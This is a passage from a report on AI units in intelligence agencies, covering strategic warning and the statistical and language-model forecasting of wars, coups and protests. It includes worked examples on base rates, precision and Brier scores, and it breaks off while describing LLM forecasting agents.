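# AI units in intelligence agencies: anticipating threats, and the risks of using AI in security work

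## Strategic warning and the kinds of AI unit that could serve it

Warning intelligence looks for dangers early enough for a government to act on them. It became a specialism in the first years of the Cold War. Pearl Harbor had shown that a war could begin without a declaration, and long-range weapons had made surprise attacks more dangerous. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes this history from first-hand experience. Grabo was a US government analyst from 1942 to 1980 and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. It mostly covers military movements. A list of threats drawn up today would also include pandemics, large cyberattacks and AI systems themselves.

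Governments now want AI to help with this work, and several agencies have set up AI teams. But "AI unit" can mean a group that forecasts wars, sorts satellite pictures, studies dangerous AI models or signs software contracts. Success at one of these jobs is poor evidence of success at the others.

Four organisations matter most. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits spies abroad and writes analysis for the president and other officials. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and the signals that radars and weapons systems emit, and it also works on cyberdefence (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community, including the CIA and NSA, and sets standards for their analysis. GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart.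 It is also the parent of the country's National Cyber Security Centre (Martin, *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow*, 2026).

The ODNI has had an unsettled year. In July 2026 the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director, replacing an acting chief who had cut the office's staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*). By November he was due to run the White House cyber office temporarily, on top of his intelligence and AI duties (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*).

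### From collection to decision

The CIA's *The intelligence cycle*, a short public briefing, sets out five steps. Officers plan what they need to find out to answer an official's question. They collect information, some openly from newspapers and broadcasts and some secretly with listening devices and satellites. They process the raw material into reports, analyse what it means and what might happen next, and send the result to the official. In practice, an impatient official may want the raw reporting before anyone has analysed it, and in 2011 the Director of National Intelligence introduced a version of the cycle in which the steps overlap and evaluation happens throughout.

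AI could be used at any step, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, wanted it used at all of them. Its *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* (2021) recommended that machines process all available data before a human analyst reviews any of it.

The riskiest step in warning is the last one, when analysts must pass on their judgement and convince others of it. Grabo treats a warning as a judgement, closer to a belief than to a fact, and it has no effect if analysts keep it to themselves. She recalls a meeting at which someone pointed out that analysts using her methods had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's entry into that war. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, since no one had believed them.

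How early a warning comes determines what an official can do with it. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines tactical warning as warning of a specific incident, covering when, where and how an adversary will strike. Strategic warning concerns a change in the level or character of a threat, and it comes well before there are signs of any particular attack, while leaders can still change policy or prepare. For Grabo, tactical warning strictly belongs to the front-line commander or the radar operator, who can see the attackers already moving. She also insists that judging whether an enemy will probably attack is separate from judging when. She leaves open whether a warning in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet forces entered Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical. Common usage today is close to Davis's, with tactical warning meaning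 hours to days of notice.

Davis thinks strategic warning is the more neglected of the two. A householder cannot know which night a burglar will come, but can still fit good locks and an alarm. Because some surprises will always get through, he argues, warning should aim to limit damage, and predictive accuracy is only a means to that. A government that has prepared may well fare better in a surprise attack than an unprepared one that gets notice. This standard is hard for an AI forecasting system to meet, because its forecasts could be excellent and still make no difference. On Davis's reading of the public record, officials received and believed a strategic warning before 11 September 2001 but did not take measures to match.

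Analysts base warnings on indicators. Grabo defines an indicator as a step that an adversary would be expected to take before hostilities, with calling up reservists a standard example. Analysts list these steps in advance so that they can watch for them. Information that a step is being taken is an *indication*, and Grabo complains that outsiders confuse the two terms. Almost anything can be an indication, including the absence of something that should be there.

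Older information is often more useful than the newest. Grabo describes fragments that looked worthless when they arrived but made sense months later alongside another fragment, if somebody had kept them. She also notes that the signs sometimes thin out ten days or two weeks before an attack, once the preparations are complete, so an analyst who reads only the latest reports may think the danger is passing. Both are reasons to use a machine that can reread a whole archive every morning, which no human analyst has time to do.

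### Secrets and mysteries

Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction distinguished secrets from mysteries, in a passage that appears in geopolitic.ro (2024). A secret, such as an enemy's order of battle, is hidden but can be learned, while a mystery, such as what a leader truly believes, has no answer yet. Gregory Treverton, who once managed the production of America's National Intelligence Estimates, draws nearly the same distinction in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, but uses "puzzle" instead of "secret". He writes that the answer to a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, so an analyst can frame it but cannot solve it.

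The boundary is less clear than the terms imply. Butler counted an enemy's intentions among the things that can be known, and a signed war plan in a safe is certainly a secret. But the plan does not establish whether the leader who signed it will carry it out. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), an essay by a CIA analyst, reports a senior colleague's remark that even with a seat in a foreign country's cabinet meeting, he could not necessarily say what that country would do.

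Roughly, detection finds something that already exists or is under way, while forecasting puts a probability on something that has not happened. AI can have a large advantage in detection. Zegart (2021), in *The Moment of Reckoning*, cites a Stanford study in which an algorithm counted trucks crossing from China to North Korea in hundreds of satellite images, 225 times faster than an experienced analyst and just as accurately. But even a perfect count does not explain why the trucks are crossing or predict whether they will continue to cross.

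There is reason to be cautious about the expectation, common in the official literature and shared by the NSCAI, that combining data from every source will allow accurate predictions that were not possible before. This is plausible for secrets, since the missing information may well be somewhere in the data. Mysteries, as Treverton observes, often come with too much information already, and adding more data also adds noise. He gives the example of Iraq, where American intelligence treated Saddam Hussein's weapons as a puzzle about hardware and got it wrong. Treating them as a mystery might have turned attention to Saddam's thinking, and to the possibility that he feared his neighbours more than the United States and was bluffing.

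Bobby W. reports that analysts still do quite well when they extrapolate from the present over short periods, and that research has found ways for individuals and teams to improve. They do badly at predicting sharp breaks with the past, the timing of those breaks, and anything more than a few years out. In 1983 a review panel set up by the Director of Central Intelligence examined judgements that had preceded major surprises, and blamed the worst of them on single-outcome forecasts with a "prejudice toward continuity". This is a problem for strategic warning in particular, because its purpose is to anticipate breaks in continuity. Bobby W. advises analysts to describe several possible futures, say how likely each one is, and list the signposts that would show which of them is arriving.

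### Keeping score

A claim that an AI system "predicts 80% of wars" means very little without other numbers. Suppose a model covers 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), and war breaks out in 10 of them. The *base rate*, or how often an event occurs among the cases where it could, is 1%. The model flags 8 of the 10 outbreaks, so its *recall*, the share of real events that it flagged, is 80%. It also wrongly flags 20% of the country-years without an outbreak.

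| | War breaks out | Quiet year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 198 | 206 |
| No alarm | 2 | 792 | 794 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that were right. Here it is 8 out of 206, or about 4%. The quiet years do the damage, because they outnumber the wars 99 to 1, and a modest error rate among them swamps everything else. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

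With these numbers, precision is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%. Better recall barely helps, because a model that caught all 10 wars with the same false-alarm rate would still have a precision under 5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 1% would raise precision to about 45%. Overall accuracy is misleading here, since the model is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right in 990.

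The alarms are informative, since a flagged country has nearly four times the average risk of war and an unflagged one has about a quarter of it. But the average risk is so low that even a flagged country is unlikely to go to war. American intelligence standards tie words to ranges of probability, and in the version printed by Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, "remote" means anything from 1% to 5%. An analyst following these standards would have to tell the minister that the chance of war in a country flagged by this model was remote.

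When an alarm has a 4% chance of being true, or about one in 26, a precaution is worth taking only if it would avert a loss more than 26 times its cost. An extra satellite pass easily meets that condition, but mobilising an army may not. Davis also points out that officials remember warnings that came to nothing.

Many forecasting systems give probabilities rather than alarms, so their accuracy has to be measured differently. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. The fixed vocabulary allows human analysts' calibration to be checked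 too. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so if only a third of the events an agency calls "likely" happen, those judgements are poorly calibrated.

Both measures can make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. In the example above, a forecaster who gave every country a 1% chance of war every year would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of about 0.01, close to the ideal of zero, without distinguishing one country from another. A low score on wars or coups is therefore informative only when compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate on the same questions.

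### Four jobs under one name

A possible Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which imports almost all its fuel, is an example of a threat that strategic warning tries to anticipate. The Taiwan Strait occasionally required urgent warning work even in Grabo's time. An "AI unit" could contribute in four ways that have little in common.

The unit could make forecasts. Someone would write a question precise enough to score, such as whether Chinese ships will stop merchant traffic to Taiwan before the end of next year, and an AI system would estimate the probability and revise it as news arrives. Choosing a base rate is difficult because past crises in the strait, blockades anywhere and Chinese military exercises would each give a different figure. Beijing may not have decided, in which case the question is a mystery and a probability is the best that anyone can offer. Even so, a rise from 2% to 6% over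 a summer might be enough to justify stocking up on fuel, which would make the forecast strategic warning in Davis's sense.

An AI system can also sift satellite images, intercepts and shipping records for signs of steps that planners in Beijing would have to take, such as gathering coast guard ships in unusual numbers or moving fuel to unexpected ports. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, is referring to this sort of work in Defense One's report when he talks about using AI to "triage so much more" and to do in far less time what now takes days or weeks. Sifting is best suited to tactical warning, though it could reveal a slow build-up months ahead. It is also open to deception, since Chinese planners know that satellites are overhead and can disguise preparations as an exercise.

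A third team would study AI as a source of danger and pay little attention to the Chinese navy. It would assess whether a new model could help attackers shut down Taiwan's ports and power grid at the start of a blockade. For this it would need access to models and people who can test them. In an executive order of June 2026, the US president told security agencies to create classified tests of AI hacking ability and asked developers to let the government use the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. British officials share this concern, and the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, told the world to prepare for "broad, complex cyber disruption", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* (2026).

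The remaining job is buying AI for the agency and keeping it secure. This work produces no warnings itself, but it determines whether analysts have a capable model on their classified network when the ships move, whether the supplier allows that use, and whether anyone has tampered with the system. The NSCAI wanted agencies to weigh the technical dangers of new software against the operational risk of falling behind.

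The four jobs support one another, since forecasts can help collectors decide where to look and a sifted archive gives forecasters evidence for updating their estimates. But they need different staff and fail in different ways. Sifters can be judged on recall and precision, while forecasters need Brier scores over hundreds of questions. A team that watches for dangerous AI has few past disasters to test itself against, and a procurement office can meet all its targets while the agency fails to foresee a war. An organisation chart rarely shows which job a unit does. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the NSA is creating a "mission center" for AI. The agency as a whole is already involved in at least three of the four jobs.

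## Statistical forecasting of wars, coups and unrest

A statistical forecast of political violence starts with a table. Each row usually covers one country in one year, but it can also cover a month, or one city on one day. The columns hold facts such as how the rulers took office or how often the opposition denounced them, and the last column records whether a war, coup or riot followed. A computer finds the weights for these facts that best separate the rows where such an event followed from the rest. Forecasters then apply those weights to current data, for which the outcome is not yet known.

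Many of the best-known models use logistic regression, which adds up the weighted facts and turns the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + ...))

Each *x* is a fact about the country, each *b* is the weight given to that fact, and *a* is a constant. Raising an *x* by one multiplies the odds of the event by e^b, so a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles them.

*Technical Forecasting of Political Conflict* (Schrodt, 2017) reports that models that forecast conflict 6 to 24 months ahead tend to reach the same accuracy whatever technique they use, with an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.8. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Schrodt, a political scientist who helped to build several of these systems, calls this 80%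 accuracy. Other forecasters use the same phrase for recall (the share of actual events that a model predicted) or for the share of all predictions that were correct, so figures from different programmes are rarely comparable.

### Countries at risk, two years out

In 1994 Vice President Al Gore prompted the creation of a State Failure Task Force, in which academics worked as consultants to the CIA. It later became the Political Instability Task Force. King and Zeng published the first independent evaluation of its forecasts in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (2001). The Task Force's best-known model came some years later.

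Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, set out to predict civil wars, genocides, and what they call adverse regime changes, which are mostly lurches from democracy towards dictatorship. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, in about 7,500 country-years, for a base rate of 1.9%. They expected to need a complicated model, probably a different one for each kind of crisis. After testing a long list of candidates, they kept four variables, measured two years before the event:

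- **Type of regime.** The most dangerous type is a partial democracy with "factionalism", where leaders compete in elections but politics has split into uncompromising blocs. Its odds of instability are about 37 times those of a full autocracy such as North Korea.
- **Infant mortality**, which serves as a stand-in for development. A country at the 75th percentile has nearly seven times the odds of one at the 25th.
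- **Wars next door.** Having four or more neighbours in armed conflict multiplies the odds by about 22, although the uncertainty is huge (the 95% interval runs from 3 to 142).
- **State discrimination** against a minority, which roughly doubles the odds.

Income, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing useful once these four were in the model. Neural networks did not do substantially better either.

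Factionalism is the model's most powerful variable and also the easiest to criticise. Coders consider low-level violence when deciding whether a country is factional, so the political scientist James Vreeland objected that the model was partly using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and civil violence. The effect of factionalism did not shrink, as it should have if factionalism had been a proxy for unrest. This is a reasonable answer to the statistical objection, but the model still relies on someone's judgement about when ordinary political hatred becomes factionalism.

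The team measured the model's headline accuracy on a sample built with a method from medical research on rare diseases, because a random draw of country-years would contain almost no onsets. For every country that fell into crisis, they picked three stable countries from the same region. If an African state collapsed in 1969, they compared its 1967 data with 1967 data from three African states that had no instability from 1965 to 1971. The sample had 117 onsets and 351 controls. They set the alarm threshold so that the model made errors at about the same rate in both groups, and it classified 80.3% of the onsets and 81.8% of the controls correctly.

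In that sample, one row in four ends in a crisis, compared with about one in fifty in the real world. Goldstone and colleagues also ran a test closer to an analyst's job. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they ranked every eligible country using weights estimated only from earlier data, and counted the top fifth as alarms. The matched-sample counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

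| | Matched sample | All eligible countries, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Onsets flagged | 94 of 117 | 18 of 21 |
| Stable cases wrongly flagged | 64 of 351 | 233 of 1,225 |
| Base rate | 25% | 1.7% |
| Precision | 59% | 7% |

The error rates hardly differ between the two columns, but precision is much lower in the test on all countries because of the base-rate arithmetic described earlier. The drop is even steeper among the riskiest tenth of cases. In the matched samples, 87% of these cases had a crisis two years later, compared with 14 out of roughly 125, or 11%, in the test on all countries.

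Forecasters can correct for the artificial sample with a short formula:

real odds = reported odds × (odds of an onset in the world ÷ odds of an onset in the sample)

With a base rate of 1.9% in the world and 25% in the sample, the term in brackets is about 0.058, so a reported probability of 50% means a real one of about 5.5%. The early Task Force left out this correction. King's 2005 blog post *State Failure* gives two examples. The Task Force put the risk of state failure at 0.72 in Brazil and 0.45 in Somalia, when its own model implied 0.11 and 0.04. Goldstone and colleagues did make the correction when they ranked countries.

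Their test on 1995 to 2004 was still easier than a real forecast. They re-estimated the weights each year without looking ahead, but they had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003. The model did, though, put three of the four onsets that they later added to their records in the top fifth. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested the model on newer data and found that its predictive power had peaked in exactly the period that the original team used for validation. It did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings, which struck autocracies that the model treats as fairly safe, explain only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. If so, handling the old data more carefully would not have prevented the decline.

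The model is more useful as a watch list than its 7% precision suggests. An 11% annual risk would compound to about 44% over five years if it persisted, and Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries entering the riskiest tenth have a crisis within that time. Accuracy also falls only slightly, to 75%, when the lead time doubles to four years. Schrodt sees the same pattern in other projects and infers that slow structural conditions matter more than short-term triggers, which he thinks people mostly use to explain events afterwards. A government could use such a list to decide which embassies need an evacuation plan or which languages to teach, but not to choose which week to evacuate.

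The American government had funded Polity, the dataset behind the model's regime variable, since 1994. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, reports that the funding ended on 29 February 2020, after a Task Force consultant developed an algorithm to automate the coding. The centre points out that checking the algorithm would require new human-coded scores. Other researchers have continued to use the Task Force's data, including Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), who proposed even smaller models for forecasting one and two years ahead.

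### Crises by the month

A regional military commander needs indicators that change faster than infant mortality. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS). *Technical Political Forecasting using Event Data* (Schrodt, 2012) puts the project's funding at $40 million for 2007 to 2011 and calls it the largest quantitative conflict project since the 1970s. ICEWS initially covered 29 countries in US Pacific Command's area, home to about half the world's population.

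ICEWS was fast because it drew on news reports, which software reduced to who did what to whom. Schrodt gives the example of a sentence from a 2007 article saying that Iraqi leaders had criticised Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants. The program extracts two events from it, Iraq's government criticising Turkey and Turkey attacking Kurdish rebels. In the first phase it processed 8 million stories, reading only the first four sentences of each, and produced 3 million events. The results were rough, but Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012) say in *Stepping into the Future* that a better version of the software raised the share of correctly coded events from 50% to over 70%, while human coders reach about 80% at best.

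Ward and colleagues at Duke University built models of rebellion (a fight for autonomy), insurgency (a fight to overthrow the government), ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crisis and international crisis. They combined the news events with slower-changing data on elections, wealth and excluded ethnic groups, and let the weight of each factor differ between types of country. In the rebellion model, for example, hostile words between government and opposition raise the risk most where one or two ethnic groups are shut out of power, and hardly at all where none are.

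Their forecasts were for three months ahead. On data they had held back from fitting, the five models had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 and Brier scores of 0.03 to 0.08. The two groups were predicting different things, so these results can't be compared directly with the Task Force's, which look far worse. Goldstone and colleagues excluded countries already in crisis and tried to predict new crises, while the ICEWS models predicted whether a crisis would be present in a given month. Most months of a long rebellion directly follow another month of it. In later slides, Schrodt says that past conflict predicts present conflict so well that the real challenge is forecasting when violence starts and stops.

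A stricter test by Ward and colleagues has the same limitation. They forecast insurgencies for the first three months of 2011 using data that they had not used to build the model. This was a precaution against what they call "second-order over-fitting", in which researchers keep adjusting a model until it also does well on the data they held back. The model ranked the Philippines and India highest, and both had insurgencies, but both had already been fighting Maoist guerrillas for decades. Nepal also scored high but had no insurgency. The only recorded insurgency the model missed was a single event in Cambodia, which the team suspects was a border clash with Thailand that the software miscoded.

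The Brier scores look less impressive when compared with the base rate. If insurgency were present in 10% of country-months, forecasting 10% every time would score 0.09, so the model's 0.06 would be a modest improvement. A forecast that simply repeated last month's situation would be much harder to beat.

Ward and colleagues also combined the five models into one probability of any crisis, and they acknowledge that this combined forecast over-predicts. Combining forecasts this way can easily make a warning system alarmist. If each of the five crises has a 25% chance, and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. In practice, crises are not independent, since an insurgency and a domestic political crisis often occur together.

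ICEWS lasted longer after losing its first sponsor than most research programmes do. The Office of Naval Research took over the funding until 2013, according to the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics. *Wired* magazine criticised the system in 2011 for missing the Arab Spring, unfairly, because it covered only Asia at the time. By about 2015 it covered 177 countries and had become a "program of record", with an established place in the defence budget, according to *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. A classified version went into the planning network of US Strategic Command.

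The evidence for ICEWS's later performance comes mainly from its contractor, Lockheed Martin. A Lockheed Martin manager told AFCEA that analysts had forecast a possible domestic crisis in Paraguay three months before parliament removed the president in June 2012. That may well have been a good forecast, but judging it would require knowing how many other countries had the same warning that spring. *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, a Lockheed Martin product page, advertises accuracy of more than 80% in one paragraph and more than 90% in another. The programme's own measure was overall accuracy, which a system can raise by forecasting peace every month in stable countries such as Australia. DARPA's original targets were more informative. In the first phase, the system met them for rebellion, insurgency and ethnic violence, but the list of successes did not include domestic or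 international crises.

### Protests by the day

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, pursued shorter-term forecasts through its Open Source Indicators programme. "Open source" here means information that anyone can get without privileged access. One result was EMBERS, which a group led from Virginia Tech ran continuously from November 2012 to forecast protests in ten Latin American countries. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*, attribute the choice of region to its frequent protests, good newspaper coverage of them and many social media users, which together provided plenty of data to learn from and a reliable way to check the forecasts.

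EMBERS sent out about 40 alerts a day with no human involved. Each alert gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability. Five models produced the alerts, and another program merged duplicates and selected which to send. The most productive model searched news, Facebook and Twitter for announcements, looking for phrases such as "plan to strike" near a future date and ignoring tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. Another started with a few words like "protest" and added new ones as the conversation developed, which allowed it to detect anger over a toilet paper shortage in Venezuela. A third used food prices, exchange rates and the number of people using Tor, a service that hides a user's identity online. The fourth tracked how calls to action spread on Twitter, and the fifth used how often protests had happened before.

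The scoring was unusually strict by the standards of this field. The alerts went to IARPA by email as soon as the system generated them, so nobody could revise them afterwards. Human analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers and compared the two. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, published the results against IARPA's targets:

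| | Target, month 36 | Result, month 12 | Result, month 24 | Result, month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time (days) | 7 | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Quality of matched alerts (out of 4) | 3.5 | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The quality score gives up to one point each for date, place, group and type of protest, and EMBERS scored slightly below the target every year.

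The gap between a precision of 87% and the Task Force's 7% is weak evidence about which team had the better method. These ten countries together had hundreds of protests a month, so an alert had many chances to be right. The matching rules also helped, because lead time ran to the day a newspaper reported the protest. An alert sent after the crowd had gathered could still count if it came before the newspaper report. The best evidence of skill is that EMBERS produced almost twice as many alerts that were right in every detail as a simple model that assumed the recent past would continue. That is a solid improvement, but it also means that a program with no access to Twitter or Facebook could have produced about half of those alerts.

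Muthiah and colleagues describe several of EMBERS's failures. In June 2013 a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed the start but then tracked the movement's growth and spread, and 68% of its alerts came from the model that looked for announcements. In March 2015 EMBERS failed to predict a surge in Brazilian protests because the developers had switched to software that didn't support Portuguese and had adapted its Spanish rules for recognising dates instead. In Mexico protesters arranged a national day of action for 1 December 2014 under the tag "#1Dmx", which EMBERS could not read as a date.

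Muthiah and colleagues sort protests by whether anyone can know their cause and timing in advance. Planned marches are easy to forecast because the organisers want people to know when to turn up. This is close to detection, since the planning is already under way. Spontaneous protests come from known grievances, but their timing is unknown because forecasters struggle to tell which insult or price rise will set them off. The team doubts that anyone can forecast the beginnings of something like the rise of the Islamic State, though they think models could track its momentum afterwards.

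Some analysts using EMBERS raised the number of alerts and sifted them by hand, while others wanted a few reliable alerts about one country to test an idea, such as whether swings in the oil price cause unrest in Venezuela. The developers let users choose between the two. They also recognised that governments could abuse protest forecasts. They argue that a government might use a forecast to address a grievance before people protest, and that dictatorships sometimes collapse because rulers don't know what citizens think. That may be true, but police could also use a forecast to arrest the organisers before a protest.

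### People as the benchmark

IARPA also tested how well people could forecast world events. From 2011 to 2015 it ran a tournament in which research teams recruited people to answer precise questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In Schrodt's summary, about 90% of its forecasters did no better than chance, but a small group of "superforecasters" were right 80% to 85% of the time and stayed that accurate from year to year. They did even better in teams. Subject expertise improved accuracy by only about 2%.

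Schrodt notes that these scores are similar to those of the Task Force and ICEWS. This is weak evidence that people and models forecast equally well, because they were tested on different questions. Whether a country will have a civil war is easy to predict for most countries in most years, whereas tournament organisers try to pick questions on which informed people disagree.

The tournament's most famous and most disputed result comes from 2013, when the press reported that the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to intercepts and other secrets. The two groups combined their forecasts differently, so the result is not the proof that secrets are overrated that many people have taken it to be. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the probability. The Good Judgment Project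 pooled individual estimates with an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the average closer to 0 or 1. The algorithm may account for some of the gap, possibly most of it. The questions also had to be ones the public could answer, which probably excluded many where secret information would have helped most. The result does support using better methods to combine analysts' forecasts, which would cost an agency very little.

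### What the 2025 assessment found

In April 2025 two research organisations, the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, published a joint study of the field. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, reviewed recent research and interviewed officials, academics and companies. They concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. They sorted existing models into three types:

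| What the model produces | Usual window |
|---|---|
| A score for a country's risk of instability | Years |
| The uncertain outcome of an expected event, such as an election | Months |
| The location of events | Days to weeks |

The Task Force's model belongs in the first row and EMBERS roughly in the last. Some interviewees were dismissive of country scores, because policymakers can tell without a model that Niger is less stable than Denmark. That objection is stronger for a world map of risk than for a ranking of Niger against its neighbours, which is the comparison Goldstone and colleagues designed their sample to make.

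The windows reflect common practice more than any fixed rule of forecasting. VIEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for countries and for small squares on a map. Its organisers have also run prediction competitions between research teams. In the first, teams predicted the *change* in deaths across Africa. This avoided the problem that makes ICEWS look more accurate than it is, because a model that assumes every war will carry on as before predicts a change of zero and gets no credit for identifying wars already under way.

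The US military's Raven Sentry had one of the shorter forecasting horizons. It predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan from records of past attacks, the weather, news, social media and commercial satellite images, and its warnings prompted analysts to look more closely at particular districts. Its developers reported that by late 2020, attacks followed about 70% of its strongest warnings. They considered the system about as accurate as a human analyst and much faster. The 70% figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many attacks came without a strong warning. The project ended when American forces left in August 2021. Raven Sentry could draw on a long record of similar attacks by the same enemy, and few of the threats that worry national leaders have a comparable record.

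Balakrishnan and colleagues identify scarce data as the first obstacle. They point out that weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but a rare political event is not just a bigger version of a common one. Most datasets hold a few dozen inconsistently recorded cases, and the researchers propose a three-phase programme that would begin by improving them. Ideally, they write, researchers would have tens of thousands of conflicts and crises to learn from. Better record-keeping can't supply that many, because Goldstone and colleagues found only 141 serious episodes in 49 years. Researchers can get more cases by counting smaller events, such as riots, but a model trained on riots may be little use for forecasting a state's collapse.

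If a government heeds a warning and prevents a war, the correct forecast will also look like a false alarm. Schrodt therefore lists effective policy among the sources of error that no model can remove. Some of the 233 wrongly flagged cases in the Task Force's test may have been crises that somebody averted, but nobody can say how many.

### Seeing an army and knowing a decision

The other obstacle is that wars and coups often depend on what a few people decide. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention impulsive leaders, dissenting advisers and people whom no agency would think of watching, such as the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. The CIA has tried using AI to help its analysts anticipate foreign leaders. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that "digital twins", simulations of particular people, could come very close to predicting them, but give no test results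 to support this. Schrodt notes that in game theory a player sometimes does best by choosing at random, because an opponent who can predict a move can counter it. A leader planning a surprise attack therefore has a strong incentive to be hard to simulate, however good the technology is.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 illustrates the difference between detecting a military build-up and predicting whether it will lead to war. Russia massed around 100,000 troops near the border in spring 2021, pulled many of them back, and began another build-up that autumn. Commercial satellites photographed the camps, and anyone with an internet connection could see the images, so the problem of detection was largely solved by December.

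It was harder to tell whether Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. American officials had much better sources than photographs and had been warning of an invasion for months, but on 11 February they still would not say that he had made a final decision. A week later President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had. French military intelligence knew about the same forces but judged that the toll of conquering Ukraine would deter him. The French were right that the toll would be enormous but misjudged how Putin saw it, and more photographs of tanks would not have corrected that mistake.

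In the forecasting table from the start of this section, the rows for spring and autumn 2021 would have looked much alike, with the same two countries, the same border and similar numbers of troops. Yet the spring build-up was followed by a withdrawal and the autumn one by the largest war in Europe since 1945. A specialist could have noticed differences, such as the equipment that Russia left behind in the spring, but a model needs many past cases to learn how much such differences matter, and there are very few build-ups of this size. If one in four of them had ended in invasion, a well-calibrated model would have given a probability of about 25%. That would have been a valuable warning, but also compatible with the French view.

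Putin's decision could not be discovered before he made it, and it was secret afterwards. A statistical model that uses public news and satellite data can detect such a decision only through the preparations that follow it, and a leader who is bluffing will order many of the same preparations.

Some companies nevertheless say that they predicted the invasion. A single correct forecast cannot establish that a system is calibrated, since a program that raised the alarm at every Russian build-up would also have been right in 2022. Balakrishnan and colleagues are therefore too generous when they cite the "reportedly accurate" predictions of Rhombus Power, an American AI firm, as showing the clear advantages that AI could have in forecasting. To tell skill from luck, outsiders would need the company's dated forecasts for spring 2021 and for every other border it was watching.

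Most of the people Balakrishnan and colleagues consulted have the more modest hope that AI could track the conditions that make a war more likely and, once a shock has occurred, help analysts work through what might happen next. The study compares this to mapping the dry wood in a forest without knowing when someone will strike a match. Governments can act on that kind of warning. Britain, for example, began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in mid-January 2022, a month before Biden said Putin had decided to invade.

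## Language models as forecasters and analysts

Statistical models of conflict learn from tables of past cases, but there have been too few wars to provide enough data. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly avoid this problem because they work from ordinary text. They learn a good deal of history in training, and with a search tool they can read that day's news about a particular border or minister without anyone first coding it into a table. Researchers have built them into AI agents that enter forecasting tournaments like the one IARPA ran for people, and the best agents now score about as well as professional forecasters.

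### From question to probability

Suppose an agent is asked whether Chinese ships will stop merchant traffic to Taiwan before the end of next year. It first needs to know exactly how the question will be settled, such as which ships count and whose report decides. It then searches for information, and the better agents use the results of each query to choose the next. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, compares search methods on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. The model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.123 without search, 0.117 when it wrote three queries at the start, and 0.114 when it could keep searching.

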